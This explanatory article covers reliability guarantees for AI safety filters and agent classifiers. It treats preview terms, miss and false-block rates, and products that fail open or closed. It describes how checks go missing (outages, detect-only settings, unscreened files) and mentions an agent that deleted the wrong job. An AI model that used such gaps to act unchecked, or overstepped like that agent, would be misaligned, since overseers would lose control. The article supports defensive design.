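# Service-level guarantees for AI safety components

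## What AI safety components and service-level guarantees are

An AI safety component is a separate part of an AI product that checks what users send, what the model sends back or what the product is about to do, and can block, change or flag it. Vendors also call these components guardrails, content filters or moderation services. A service-level guarantee is a supplier's promise about how well a computing service will work. Typically, the supplier promises that the service will be available for a certain percentage of the month and reduces the bill if it isn't. Such promises are routine in cloud computing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits to offering one for every fully released paid service, and its list has 225 entries.

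Standard service-level guarantees are a poor fit for AI safety components. Vendors release many of these components as previews, which usually carry no guarantee. The typical guarantee also concerns whether a service responds, while anyone who relies on a filter needs to know whether its responses are right. So the questions are which guarantees are possible for such a component and who should make them.

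### The path of one request

Suppose a customer types a message into a bank's chatbot. The bank's software runs an input check on the message before it reaches the language model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the usual order of steps in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding such checks to a product. The input check comes first and can allow, alter or reject the message. Most checks use a classifier, a model that sorts text into classes such as harmful and harmless. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting out AI models, has one that grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level scale from safe to high. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that reaches a filtered level returns an error code instead of an answer, and the bank's developers have to decide what the customer sees.

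If the message passes, the model writes a reply and an output check inspects it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, runs this check with a second call to a language model. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, that call compares the finished answer with numbered rules on matters such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks.

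Many chatbots stream their replies, showing text while the model is still producing it. When streaming, Azure OpenAI sends each segment as it is ready and stops when the classifiers detect content to filter, but by then the customer may have read the start of the reply. Without streaming, the service normally withholds the whole reply if the classifiers detect such content.

An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or changing files, needs a further check, because inspecting its final message is too late to prevent harm from actions it has already taken. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the human approval otherwise required for each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files run unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project folder, which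 the user can review and reverse. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier before they run. The classifier makes a fast yes-or-no pass, tuned to err on the side of blocking, and then a slower pass with written reasoning on whatever the first pass flagged. If an action is blocked, the session continues and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and turns to the human.

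Each check is typically a call to other software, sometimes another company's. NVIDIA's library, for instance, can call outside moderation services. A check can therefore be slow or down while the model is working, and the product needs a rule for that case. Azure OpenAI's rule is to complete the request without filtering.

### Trained refusals and later monitoring

Models also decline harmful requests on their own, because developers train them on examples of refusals and on human ratings of their answers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, classes this training as "behavioral alignment" and classifiers and filters as "detection and intervention". The distinction matters for guarantees because a filter has its own supplier, software version and outages, while a trained refusal is a property of the model that is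 present whenever the model is running, and customers cannot buy it separately.

An experiment by Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) shows how a filter's failure rate can differ from that of the whole product. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, they gave 970 test prompts to a small open language model, first alone and then behind Jev, a model that returns a probability that a text is harmful. Alone, the language model answered 527 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful. With Jev blocking every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, it answered only 17. Jev let 22 of the 720 through, and the language model declined five of those. The filter's failure rate was thus 3.1%, and the whole product's was 2.4%. A filter vendor could at most promise something about the first rate, but the second is the rate that affects the bank and its customers. Both are a little rough, since the researchers identified refusals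 by matching stock phrases, and a hand check of 40 supposedly harmful answers found six that were safe.

Azure OpenAI runs monitoring after the fact as a separate system, which looks for patterns of use that suggest a breach of the product's terms. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping logs because analysts can find patterns in them that real-time checks missed. This work can lead a provider to close an account or improve its next classifier, but it can't stop a user from seeing a reply that has already been delivered. An outage of a few hours is less serious for monitoring than for filtering, because analysts can review the logs the next day if they survive, while filtering has to happen before the user reads the reply.

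### Who is involved

Five parties have a stake in whether a safety component works. The component vendor supplies it, and the model provider supplies the language model. The deployer is the business or public body that offers the product to users. The end user types the requests. Third parties don't use the product but may be harmed by its output.

The first three roles can fall to one organisation or to several. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft supplies both the filter and the model. GOV.UK Chat's developers wrote their own checks, so the deployer also makes the component, although the checks still need an available language model to run them. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, offers guardrails that run on Amazon's filtering service, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, but can attach to any provider's model, according to its *How Guardrails Work*. A bank that bought these guardrails and used them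 with a third company's model would depend on three suppliers for each reply. If something harmful got through, it might take some work to establish which supplier was at fault, or whether any of them had guaranteed to block it.

End users usually deal only with the deployer and have no agreement with the company that made the filter. Third parties have no agreement with anyone. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete whichever computing job had the most similar name. That job could have belonged to someone outside the conversation who had no say over which checks were running.

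Companies sometimes give good service without a contract. Google offers the public no guarantee for its search engine because, as Google's *Service Level Objectives* puts it, "we haven't signed a contract with the whole world". But Google still has a reason to keep Search running, because users notice outages, which reduce its advertising revenue and damage its reputation. When a safety filter stops working and the product keeps running without it, most users see nothing unusual, and a person harmed as a result may never learn that a check was missing. Reputation is therefore likely to be a weaker substitute for a contract for AI safety components than for a search engine.

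### Indicators, objectives and agreements

People often say "SLA" for any reliability target. Google's engineers separate three ideas, and the separation is worth keeping.

A *service-level indicator* is a measure of how well a service is performing. The standard example is availability, the share of valid requests that succeed.

A *service-level objective* is a target value for an indicator. For workplace products such as Gmail, Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a typical published target of 99.9% availability each quarter and a stricter internal target that gives engineers time to react before customers are affected.

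A *service-level agreement*, or SLA, is a contractual promise with a stated consequence. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS rents out AI models, gives customers a credit of 10% if monthly uptime drops below 99.9%, 25% if it drops below 99%, and 100% if it drops below 95%. These service credits are discounts on the bill for the affected service. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* points out that credits do not cover a customer's lost revenue or damaged reputation.

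To tell a service-level objective from a service-level agreement, Google suggests asking what happens if the supplier misses the target. If there is no specific consequence, it is an objective.

Uptime percentages are easier to judge when converted to minutes of downtime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99% guarantee allows 432 minutes of downtime, a little over seven hours. A 99.9% guarantee allows 43.2 minutes, and a 99.99% guarantee allows 4.32 minutes. Large services often count requests instead of minutes because some part of a worldwide system is nearly always running. Google gives the example of a service with 2.5 million requests a day, where a 99.99% target allows 250 failed requests. With either measure, what the guarantee covers depends on how the contract defines downtime.

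This arithmetic does not measure whether the service's answers are correct. Google says every system should track correctness, but adds that it is often a property of the data and so usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility. That division of labour makes sense for a storage service, but a safety component has little purpose other than giving correct verdicts, so a guarantee that excludes correctness leaves out most of what its buyers are paying for.

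### Four outcomes and three rates

A safety component that blocks or allows each item can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Component blocks the item | Component lets the item through |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is harmful** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Item is harmless** | False block | Correct pass |

The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items. The *false-block rate*, or false-positive rate, is the number of false blocks divided by the number of harmless items. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a small false-block rate can mean many blocked customers if nearly all traffic is harmless.

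The *base rate* is the share of traffic that is harmful. It depends on who uses the product and what for, not on the component. In the Jev experiment the base rate was 74% (720 of 970 prompts), because the researchers took their prompts from collections meant to test refusals. Cognetti and Krishnamachari caution that such collections may not resemble real traffic. A bank's customers, for example, would probably send a much smaller share of harmful messages.

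Lowering the miss rate tends to raise the false-block rate, and vice versa. The fast first pass in Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a separate set of 52 real cases. Adding the slower second pass cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A promise about one rate is therefore worth little without a promise about the other, since a component that blocked every action would miss nothing but make the product unusable.

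### A worked example

For example, a chatbot might receive 1,000,000 requests in a 30-day month, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A safety component with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 0.4% checks each request before it takes effect.

These numbers are invented, but two are close to published measurements. The false-block rate is the one Anthropic reported for its full two-pass check. The miss rate is near the result of a larger test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands and missed 11%. Both measurements come from a programming agent's actions, and a classifier for chat messages could do better or worse. Even for a single product, the miss rate depends heavily on the test. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real cases, and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks after Anthropic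 had strengthened it. The base rate is an assumption with no measurement behind it, and the actual rates for a homework helper and an anonymous companion app would presumably fall on opposite sides of it.

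## Safety features released as previews

In the worked example, the chatbot's safety component checks every request. Whether a vendor promises nearly that much coverage depends first on the component's release stage. Software companies often release a new feature as a preview for customers to try. Their ordinary terms and support begin to apply when they later declare the feature generally available. Several AI safety features have stayed in preview for more than two years.

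### What customers give up

Under Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its standard Product Terms, customers take previews "as-is," "with all faults," and "as available". Unless a separate agreement provides otherwise, the SLA for the surrounding service does not cover previews, and customer support may not either. Microsoft can change or withdraw a preview at any time without notice, and may decide never to release it fully. In a copy of the Microsoft Cloud Agreement hosted by Summit 7, a reseller, Microsoft also excludes previews from its limited warranties and warns that its security, compliance and privacy commitments for them may be weaker.

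Microsoft gives customers 12 months' warning before it discontinues an Azure service or removes an important feature, unless security, legal or performance reasons require faster action. Previews get no such warning. A bank that built its chatbot around a preview filter could lose it overnight, whereas the bank would normally have a year to replace a released filter.

Microsoft's *Supplemental Terms of Use for Microsoft Azure Previews*, updated in November 2026, sets further conditions for generative AI previews. It describes them as not intended for live use. Microsoft employees may also review customer data flagged by automated abuse detection, unless the documentation for a particular preview rules this out. For a bank whose customers type account details into a chatbot, this may matter more than the missing SLA. Customers may only test "early access" previews internally. A simple classifier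 may not count as generative AI, in which case only the general preview clause applies.

Microsoft's Product Terms mention SLAs for "many" online services, so a service may reach general availability without one. The same terms warn that no online service is designed for uses where a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. Customers have to design their applications so that people stay reasonably safe when the service fails, and they bear the legal costs if a claim arises from such a use. When a filter leaves preview, the customer gains firmer support, more notice and perhaps an uptime promise, but these general terms do not promise that the filter's verdicts will be right.

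The AWS commitment to offer SLAs covers released paid services, so it excludes free components as well as previews. The usual remedy, a credit on the service's bill, would also be worthless for a free component such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which filters text and images. A meaningful guarantee for a free filter would need another remedy, such as a credit on the bill for the model it protects.

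### How long Azure's safety features stay in preview

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service, also powers the content filter in Azure OpenAI. Its best-known add-on detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. Han (2023) announced this add-on as a public preview on 15 November 2023 in *Azure AI Content Safety announces new features for generative AI scenarios*. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, the company renamed it Prompt Shields in March 2024 and extended it to attacks hidden in documents or images that the model reads. Prompt Shields became generally available in August 2024, nine months after the first preview.

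Other features have stayed in preview longer. Groundedness detection compares a model's reply with source documents and flags claims the documents don't support, and an optional correction step rewrites those claims. Custom categories let a customer define a new kind of unwanted content and supply examples of it. Task adherence checks whether an agent's planned action fits what the user asked for. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares to change their data plan.

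| Feature | Entered preview | Left preview |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, basic service | May 2023 | October 2023 |
| Jailbreak detection (Prompt Shields) | November 2023 | August 2024 |
| Detection of copyrighted text | November 2023 | August 2024 |
| Groundedness detection | March 2024 | Still a preview in June 2026 |
| Custom categories | May and July 2024 (two versions) | Still under preview terms in November 2026 |
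| Groundedness correction | September 2024 | Still a preview in May 2026 |
| Task adherence | By December 2025 | Still a preview in June 2026 |

For the last four features, the right-hand column gives the latest month Microsoft is known to have labeled them as previews, so some may have left preview since. Groundedness detection spent at least 27 months in preview, three times as long as jailbreak detection.

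A buyer could easily miss a preview label. In December 2025, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* labeled task adherence as a preview in its list of input limits but not in its list of features. In November 2026, Microsoft promoted groundedness detection and custom categories on its product page for Foundry Safety, its current name for these tools, without mentioning that either was or had been a preview, but the company's preview terms listed custom categories that month.

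### From research preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode, its classifier for a programming agent's actions, in March 2026 as a "research preview" for customers on the Team plan, and planned to extend it to business and developer accounts within days. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier might allow some risky actions and recommends using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

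Five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Anthropic said that teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health were by then running it as their default for production work, and that Garner Health had rolled it out to all 550 employees. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

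Anthropic had replaced its advice to use isolated environments with a narrower recommendation that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computing. But in the August announcement, Anthropic did not mention preview status, an SLA or new contract terms. Users who had never picked a setting therefore went from approving actions themselves to relying on a classifier, with no announced change in what Anthropic owed them if the classifier failed.

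The vendor decides separately whether to label a feature a preview and whether to turn it on by default. The default probably affects how many people rely on the feature more than the label does, since most users never read the terms and many never change their settings.

### Would guarantees delay safety features?

The main argument for previews is that vendors would release safety features later if they had to guarantee them first, leaving people without protection in the meantime. In the worked example, the chatbot's filter catches 900 harmful requests a month when it is always running. If a preview version ran only 95% of the time and requests went through unchecked during outages, it would catch about 855. Raising its availability to 99.9% would catch another 44 a month. If the vendor held back the filter for one month to reach that level, the improvement would take about 19 months to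 make up for the 855 requests missed during the wait. If the delay were nine months, the time jailbreak detection spent in preview, it would take more than 14 years.

This calculation strongly favours early release, but it depends on the chatbot launching on the same day either way. If the company would otherwise wait for a guaranteed filter before launching, the delay costs it revenue but exposes no one to unfiltered replies. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests arrive evenly, but attackers who noticed an outage could send far more of them while the filter was down. A vendor could also guarantee 95% at first, so that customers would know what to expect without the release being delayed.

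Supporters of previews also assume that some protection is better than none. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code use support this. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. In a company study, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, far fewer than the classifier did. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, an imperfect classifier with no warranty looks better than what many users had before.

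The premise is weaker when a preview replaces an existing check or only appears to add one. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI products, lets customers attach a set of checks, called a guardrail, to a model or an agent. Agent guardrails were in preview in June 2026. According to Microsoft, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the underlying model's guardrail, so a customer who attached one with fewer checks would lose some of the model's existing checks. Some preview controls, including groundedness and spotlighting, had no effect on agents even when a customer had added them. Spotlighting guards against malicious instructions hidden in what a tool returns. Yet Microsoft also describes a guided set-up for agents that switches on spotlighting whenever the agent uses outside tools. The two documents may describe different releases, but a customer who followed both could not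 be sure that spotlighting was working.

Another premise is that vendors need the freedom to change their filters because attacks change quickly. Microsoft did extend jailbreak detection to hidden instructions within four months of launching it. But vendors keep much of this freedom after general release. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, Microsoft can retune the classifiers behind its filters without issuing a new version of the service, and it publishes no day-by-day record of such changes. The 12-month notice period also has an exception for security. An uptime promise would rarely restrict these changes, because a retrained classifier can be just as available as the old one. An accuracy promise would be a greater burden, because the vendor would have to test every update against it.

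Previews also produce field data, which can improve a classifier. While auto mode was spreading in May and June 2026, Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The harmful sessions were the kinds of cases that researchers might not think to invent in a laboratory.

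Anthropic's most clearly documented improvement to the classifier came from deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Such testing needs some realistic data but no public preview, and vendors can collect field data without withholding support or notice. Anthropic could learn more from auto mode as a default than from a small preview, regardless of the contract's terms.

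The argument about delay is therefore strongest against accuracy guarantees. It is weaker against a modest uptime promise, and very weak against a promise to answer support requests or give notice before withdrawing a filter, because a vendor can make those promises without improving the classifier.

### When customers rely on a preview

The usual defence of preview terms, that customers have fair warning, is reasonable for a new chart in a spreadsheet program but harder to accept when the vendor gives customers reasons to rely on the feature. Microsoft tells customers that previews are for "optional evaluation", and on this view a company that uses one in a live product has accepted the risk.

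Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over text and code that its models produce. From 1 December 2023, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* required customers generating text or code with Azure OpenAI to turn on the jailbreak filter to keep this protection. Microsoft had announced jailbreak detection as a preview in its standalone filtering service 16 days earlier, and it stayed in preview there for another eight months. Customers' legal protection for a paid product therefore seems to have depended on a feature that Microsoft could withdraw without notice.

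Suggested uses can have a similar effect. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* proposes using the feature to check medical answers given to healthcare professionals and patients, "reducing the risk of medical errors". But the company's Product Terms state that its online services are not designed for situations in which an error could seriously injure someone. A hospital could reconcile the two by having a clinician review every answer, but a developer who read only the first document might not realise this was necessary.

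Other vendors build on previews too. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* (2026) describes an add-on for the company's gateway, software that sits between a business and the AI models it uses. The add-on sends prompts and replies to Azure AI Content Safety, which checks them for harmful content, jailbreaks, copyrighted material and hallucinations (statements the model made up). MuleSoft released version 1.0.0 in May 2026. The hallucination check presumably uses groundedness detection, which was still a preview. MuleSoft's customers may never have seen Microsoft's preview terms, and their users almost certainly have not.

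A related complaint is that vendors sell a model or agent as a finished product before its safeguards are finished. Microsoft made its service for running agents generally available on 16 March 2026, with an emphasis on production use (*Foundry Agent Service is GA*, 2026). The guardrails for agents that it had introduced at its Ignite conference the previous November (Microsoft, 2025) were still in preview in June 2026. They include checks on what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back, which matter most when an agent can change records or send emails.

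The agent service did launch with some protection. Microsoft's basic filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm had been generally available for more than two years by then, and an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its model. Developers can also require human approval, and Microsoft's sample code for connecting an agent to the code-hosting site GitHub sets approval to "always". But the filters were not built to check whether an action matched the user's request, and human approval is a weak substitute when people give it out of habit, as Anthropic's testers showed.

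The length of a preview is harder to judge. Microsoft may have kept groundedness detection in preview because it wasn't good enough, and in that case a preview label is better than a premature release. But a vendor has less reason to finish a feature if it can advertise the feature and collect feedback on it without owing customers an SLA or a year's notice.

### Should previews end when products depend on them?

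One possible rule would allow a safety feature to be a preview only while no generally available product depends on it. This would let vendors experiment but stop them from selling finished products whose safety features are still in preview. Whether it works depends on what counts as dependence.

Auto mode is the easiest case. Once a classifier approves actions by default on paid plans, the product depends on it, and the vendor chooses when that happens. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to put auto mode on its ordinary terms by 14 August. That seems fair, because Anthropic had already tested the feature for months and was confident enough to switch it on for people who hadn't asked for it.

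The agent service is a harder case because agents can run without their own guardrails. On a narrow reading, the service therefore doesn't depend on them, but that reading would let a vendor escape the rule by making every safety feature optional, which would be worse for users. A better test is whether the vendor recommends the feature for the use in question. In its guided set-up, Microsoft asks whether an agent can take "real-world or consequential actions" and adds task adherence if the answer is yes. By this test, the agent service depended on task adherence for exactly those agents. Yet Microsoft warns that the software packages in the same guide are previews with no SLA, and advises against using them in production.

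The copyright requirement shows how a strict rule could backfire. Microsoft would have had 16 days to finish jailbreak detection or drop the requirement, and dropping it would have removed a reason for customers to switch the filter on. But Microsoft's preview clause allows separate agreements, so the company could instead have offered support, notice and a modest uptime target to the customers it required to use the filter, while keeping the classifier itself experimental.

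In the case of MuleSoft's add-on, the rule could bind either Microsoft or MuleSoft. Microsoft can't stop every other company from building on a preview, and if it had to upgrade its terms whenever one did, it would probably release fewer previews. The seller of the dependent product is in a better position to act. MuleSoft could label the hallucination check as a preview in its own product, or make its own promise about what happens if Microsoft withdraws the check.

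Urgent fixes need an exception. If a new attack were spreading and a vendor had a promising but barely tested filter, customers would be better off getting it that day than after months of preparation. The vendor could attach the filter to a released product for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and then either offer it on ordinary terms or explain publicly why it was still a preview. Removing it automatically at the deadline would be a mistake because customers could be left exposed to the attack.

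## Failing open and failing closed

A safety component will sometimes be unable to return a verdict, whatever its contract terms. It *fails open* if the waiting request then goes ahead unchecked, and *fails closed* if the product refuses or holds the request. "Open" describes the path through the check, like a gate stuck open.

Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and replies, can be set to fail open or fail closed. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* defines FAIL_OPEN as letting the request proceed unchanged after a processing failure, and FAIL_CLOSED as rejecting it. A filter that is down can't apply the setting, so the software that called it has to do so. The same filter can therefore fail open in one product and closed in another.

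### Wrong verdicts, report-only settings and missing checks

Harmful requests can also get through when the classifier is running but wrongly judges them harmless, which is called a miss. A better classifier would reduce misses, but dealing with requests that get no verdict takes more reliable servers or a different rule for failures. In the worked example, the filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests in a month when it is always running. If harmful requests arrived evenly, failing open on 1% of requests would let through about nine more, and failures would have to affect about 11% of traffic to let through another 100.

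Some settings make a component report what it finds without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that does this, meant for evaluating a guardrail. Customers can also end up with such a setting by accident. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a command for screening all of a project's calls to Gemini models, but by default the command only turns on inspection. Customers have to run a second command before Model Armor blocks anything.

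A request may also go unchecked because no check is in its path. AISIX is an open-source gateway that, like MuleSoft's, sits between a business and its AI models. According to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, a guardrail inspects nothing until someone attaches it to something, such as a model or a team. If an administrator deletes the last attachment, the guardrail stops working and the gateway logs a single warning. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, Model Armor doesn't screen conversations with custom agents that a customer has built, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. A team that watches only for failed checks would miss both cases.

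### Why a check gives no verdict

The most obvious causes of a failed check are outages and timeouts. In a timeout, the classifier may be working but too slow. The customer often sets the time limit, and a shorter limit makes more slow checks fail. MuleSoft's gateway add-on for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails waits five seconds by default, and customers can set the limit anywhere from one to 30 seconds.

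A customer can also run out of quota. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 requests a minute, per account and region, for one guardrail interface. The chatbot in the worked example averages 23 requests a minute, so at one check per request it would reach that limit only if traffic rose to about 65 times its average. But AWS warns that it may reject sudden bursts even below the limit.

Configuration and login errors are less dramatic but can last longer. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every request to auto mode's classifier fail. According to Anthropic, auto mode then denied every action it was supposed to check until the token was refreshed.

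Anthropic lists several cases in which auto mode's classifier service is running but can't produce a usable answer. The classifier may return something the software can't read, or the conversation may be too long for the classifier. A separate safety filter may also block the conversation the classifier needs to inspect, in which case retrying won't help.

Other gaps are permanent. Model Armor isn't available in every region where Google's Agent Platform runs, and its integration with that platform can't screen PDFs or other uploaded files, so customers have to send those files to Model Armor separately. A file type that a component never checks is better treated as a limit on its coverage than as a failure, because those files go unscreened even when there is no outage.

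An unsupported language may make a safety component less accurate, but this doesn't register as a failure unless the component is built to reject languages it can't handle. As of November 2025, Microsoft had trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages and warned that quality might vary in others. A message in Welsh still gets a verdict from these filters, but the verdict may be less reliable.

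### What products do when a check fails

Azure OpenAI fails open. As of April 2026, if the filter was down or too slow, the request still completed and returned HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. Microsoft included an error note in the response, but customers had to check for it.

Google's approach depends on the product. On the Agent Platform, where developers build on Gemini models, Google skips Model Armor if it is unavailable in the region, can't be reached or returns an error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". Customers who have chosen to block harmful content still get reports of configuration errors, such as missing permissions or exhausted quotas. A request fails if it refers to a set of Model Armor rules that doesn't exist in the region handling it.

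Gemini Enterprise lets the customer choose what happens when Model Armor fails. If an administrator sets up Model Armor through the API and leaves the failure mode blank, it defaults to FAIL_CLOSED, which blocks every conversation with the assistant during a failure, including legitimate ones. The default may be different in the web console, where Google tells administrators to block conversations by turning off a switch that allows them. This suggests that the switch may be on by default.

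Setup mistakes in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails tend to fail closed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a way for a company to impose one guardrail on every Bedrock model call across its accounts. If an administrator mistypes the guardrail's identifier, all Bedrock calls in the targeted part of the organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* explains that staff or software without permission to use the guardrail also lose access to the models.

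None of this guidance covers what happens to a model call when the guardrail service is down. A customer could exhaust the guardrail quota in a test account and see whether model calls still go through. AWS might handle a real outage differently, though, so a company that needs to know should get the answer from AWS in writing.

Customers can also call a Bedrock guardrail separately from the model. If the guardrail can't respond, AWS returns an error, and the customer's own code decides what to do. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* recommends retrying after increasing delays. If the code catches the error and continues without the check, the product fails open, which the developer may not have intended. MuleSoft's add-on instead rejects the request by default, and customers have to turn on a "Fail Open" setting to let unmoderated traffic through.

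AISIX failed open by default until version 0.11.0, which changed the default to failing closed. For customers who had left the setting out of their configuration files, an outage at their filtering service after the upgrade blocks requests instead of letting them through unscanned.

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed for actions. When the server gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's turn. Auto mode fails open, with a warning, for reports from helper agents. The classifier normally reviews a helper's final report before the main agent reads it, but if the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note telling the main agent to verify the work. The risk is limited because each of the helper's actions has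 already been subject to the usual checks.

### Detecting an unfiltered reply

Microsoft's example of an unfiltered reply looks almost entirely normal. It has a status of 200, the generated text, and a `finish_reason` of "length", which also appears in replies that passed the filter. The only sign that the reply was not filtered is in the `content_filter_results` field, which contains the error code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

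Before showing a reply, the bank's software should therefore check that field for an error. If it finds one, it can withhold the reply, try again or send the text to another filter. Microsoft recommends this check, but a developer who tests only the status code and `finish_reason` will miss the error. The check would also fail if a gateway between Azure and the bank removed fields it didn't recognise. In Microsoft's example of a reply that passed the filter, the filter-results field is missing, so an unfiltered reply whose error had been removed would look the same as a filtered one.

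If the bank's code never checks for error notes, users see ordinary replies, the bank's dashboards show ordinary successes, and an uptime guarantee may count them as successes too. If the filter were unavailable for 1% of requests, the chatbot in the worked example would send 10,000 unfiltered replies a month, about ten of them to harmful requests. If one of those replies led to a complaint, the bank couldn't tell whether the filter had made a mistake or had never run, unless it had kept the full responses. Recording the error notes would also let the bank calculate its *screened share*, the share of requests that the filter checked before they took effect.

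Other products keep different records. Google Cloud's Agent Platform customers must turn on logging to see Model Armor's results. AISIX records a reason for each bypass, such as `lakera_timeout` when the outside moderation service Lakera takes too long. But an empty entry doesn't prove that AISIX checked everything, because file uploads skip its guardrails and also leave the entry empty.

Products that fail closed need good records too, because an outage can otherwise look like a wave of harmful requests. AISIX labels both "blocked" in its performance data, and operators must check a separate error label to tell them apart. The agent may also need to know the difference. Claude Code used to give its agent the same message when a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request as it did for a genuine block. Since version 2.1.225, it has told the agent that the denial isn't a judgment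 on the action and to move on to other tasks.

### Degraded modes

When its main check fails, a product can run in a *degraded mode*, with a simpler check or fewer capabilities, until that check recovers. This is a middle option between stopping and carrying on unchecked.

The most direct option is a backup classifier. In many sessions, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to review actions, and if the server doesn't review that session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. Customers of Google's Agent Platform can get a backup without building one by applying Model Armor to a whole project and also configuring Gemini's built-in safety filters. Both then run, so the built-in filters should still work when Google skips Model Armor. Customers who choose Model Armor rules for each request can't combine them with the built-in filters this way. A backup helps little if it depends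 on the same servers or account quota as the main filter.

A keyword list is cruder than a remote classifier but has fewer ways to fail. AISIX runs its keyword guardrails inside the gateway, so they don't depend on an outside service. A customer could combine a remote classifier that fails open with a local list of forbidden phrases. If the classifier went down, the list would still block exact matches, but users could get around it by rewording their requests.

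When an agent's safety classifier is down, the product can restrict the agent's tools instead of judging content. Claude Code's agent can still read files, which never needed the classifier's approval, and make most edits inside the project folder. It could therefore diagnose a bug and write a fix during an outage, but not deploy it.

A product can also ask a person to decide. If a conversation is too long for its classifier, Claude Code's auto mode shows the user an ordinary approval prompt. This helps only if someone is there and paying attention. In unattended runs with no way to ask for permission, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

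Finally, the product can hold requests in a queue until the check recovers. This suits overnight document processing or emails that can wait an hour, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot. The queue needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit expires. If the product then releases the request unchecked, it still fails open, only later. Sending hundreds of held requests to a recovering filter at once could also exhaust its quota.

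### Streamed replies and one-sided checks

When a reply is streamed, a safety check can work correctly but finish too late. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, Bedrock holds each piece of the reply until the guardrail has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background, so a user may read something harmful before Bedrock stops the stream, even though the guardrail hasn't failed. A contract is therefore more useful if it covers whether the verdict came before the content took effect.

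If the check fails halfway through a streamed reply, failing closed can only mean withholding the rest. How much the user might already have seen depends on the size of the batches in which the text is checked. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers another gateway's add-on for Bedrock guardrails, gives the example of batches of 50 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word). Smaller batches let the gateway reject a reply sooner but require more calls to the guardrail.

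The AISIX gateway holds back streamed text until a check can run. By default, it rejects a reply that exceeds its buffer, which is 256 kilobytes for many guardrails. If a customer has set the buffer to fail open, the gateway releases the held text without fully scanning it and doesn't record a bypass. But if the gateway can't read anything in a held reply, it rejects the reply even if the customer has set the guardrail to fail open. A customer's chosen failure mode may not apply to every kind of failure.

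A check can also run at the same time as the model without weakening protection. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode in which an open-source gateway sends the prompt to the guardrail and the model together, but withholds the reply until the guardrail has finished. For a plain chatbot, this is as safe as checking first.

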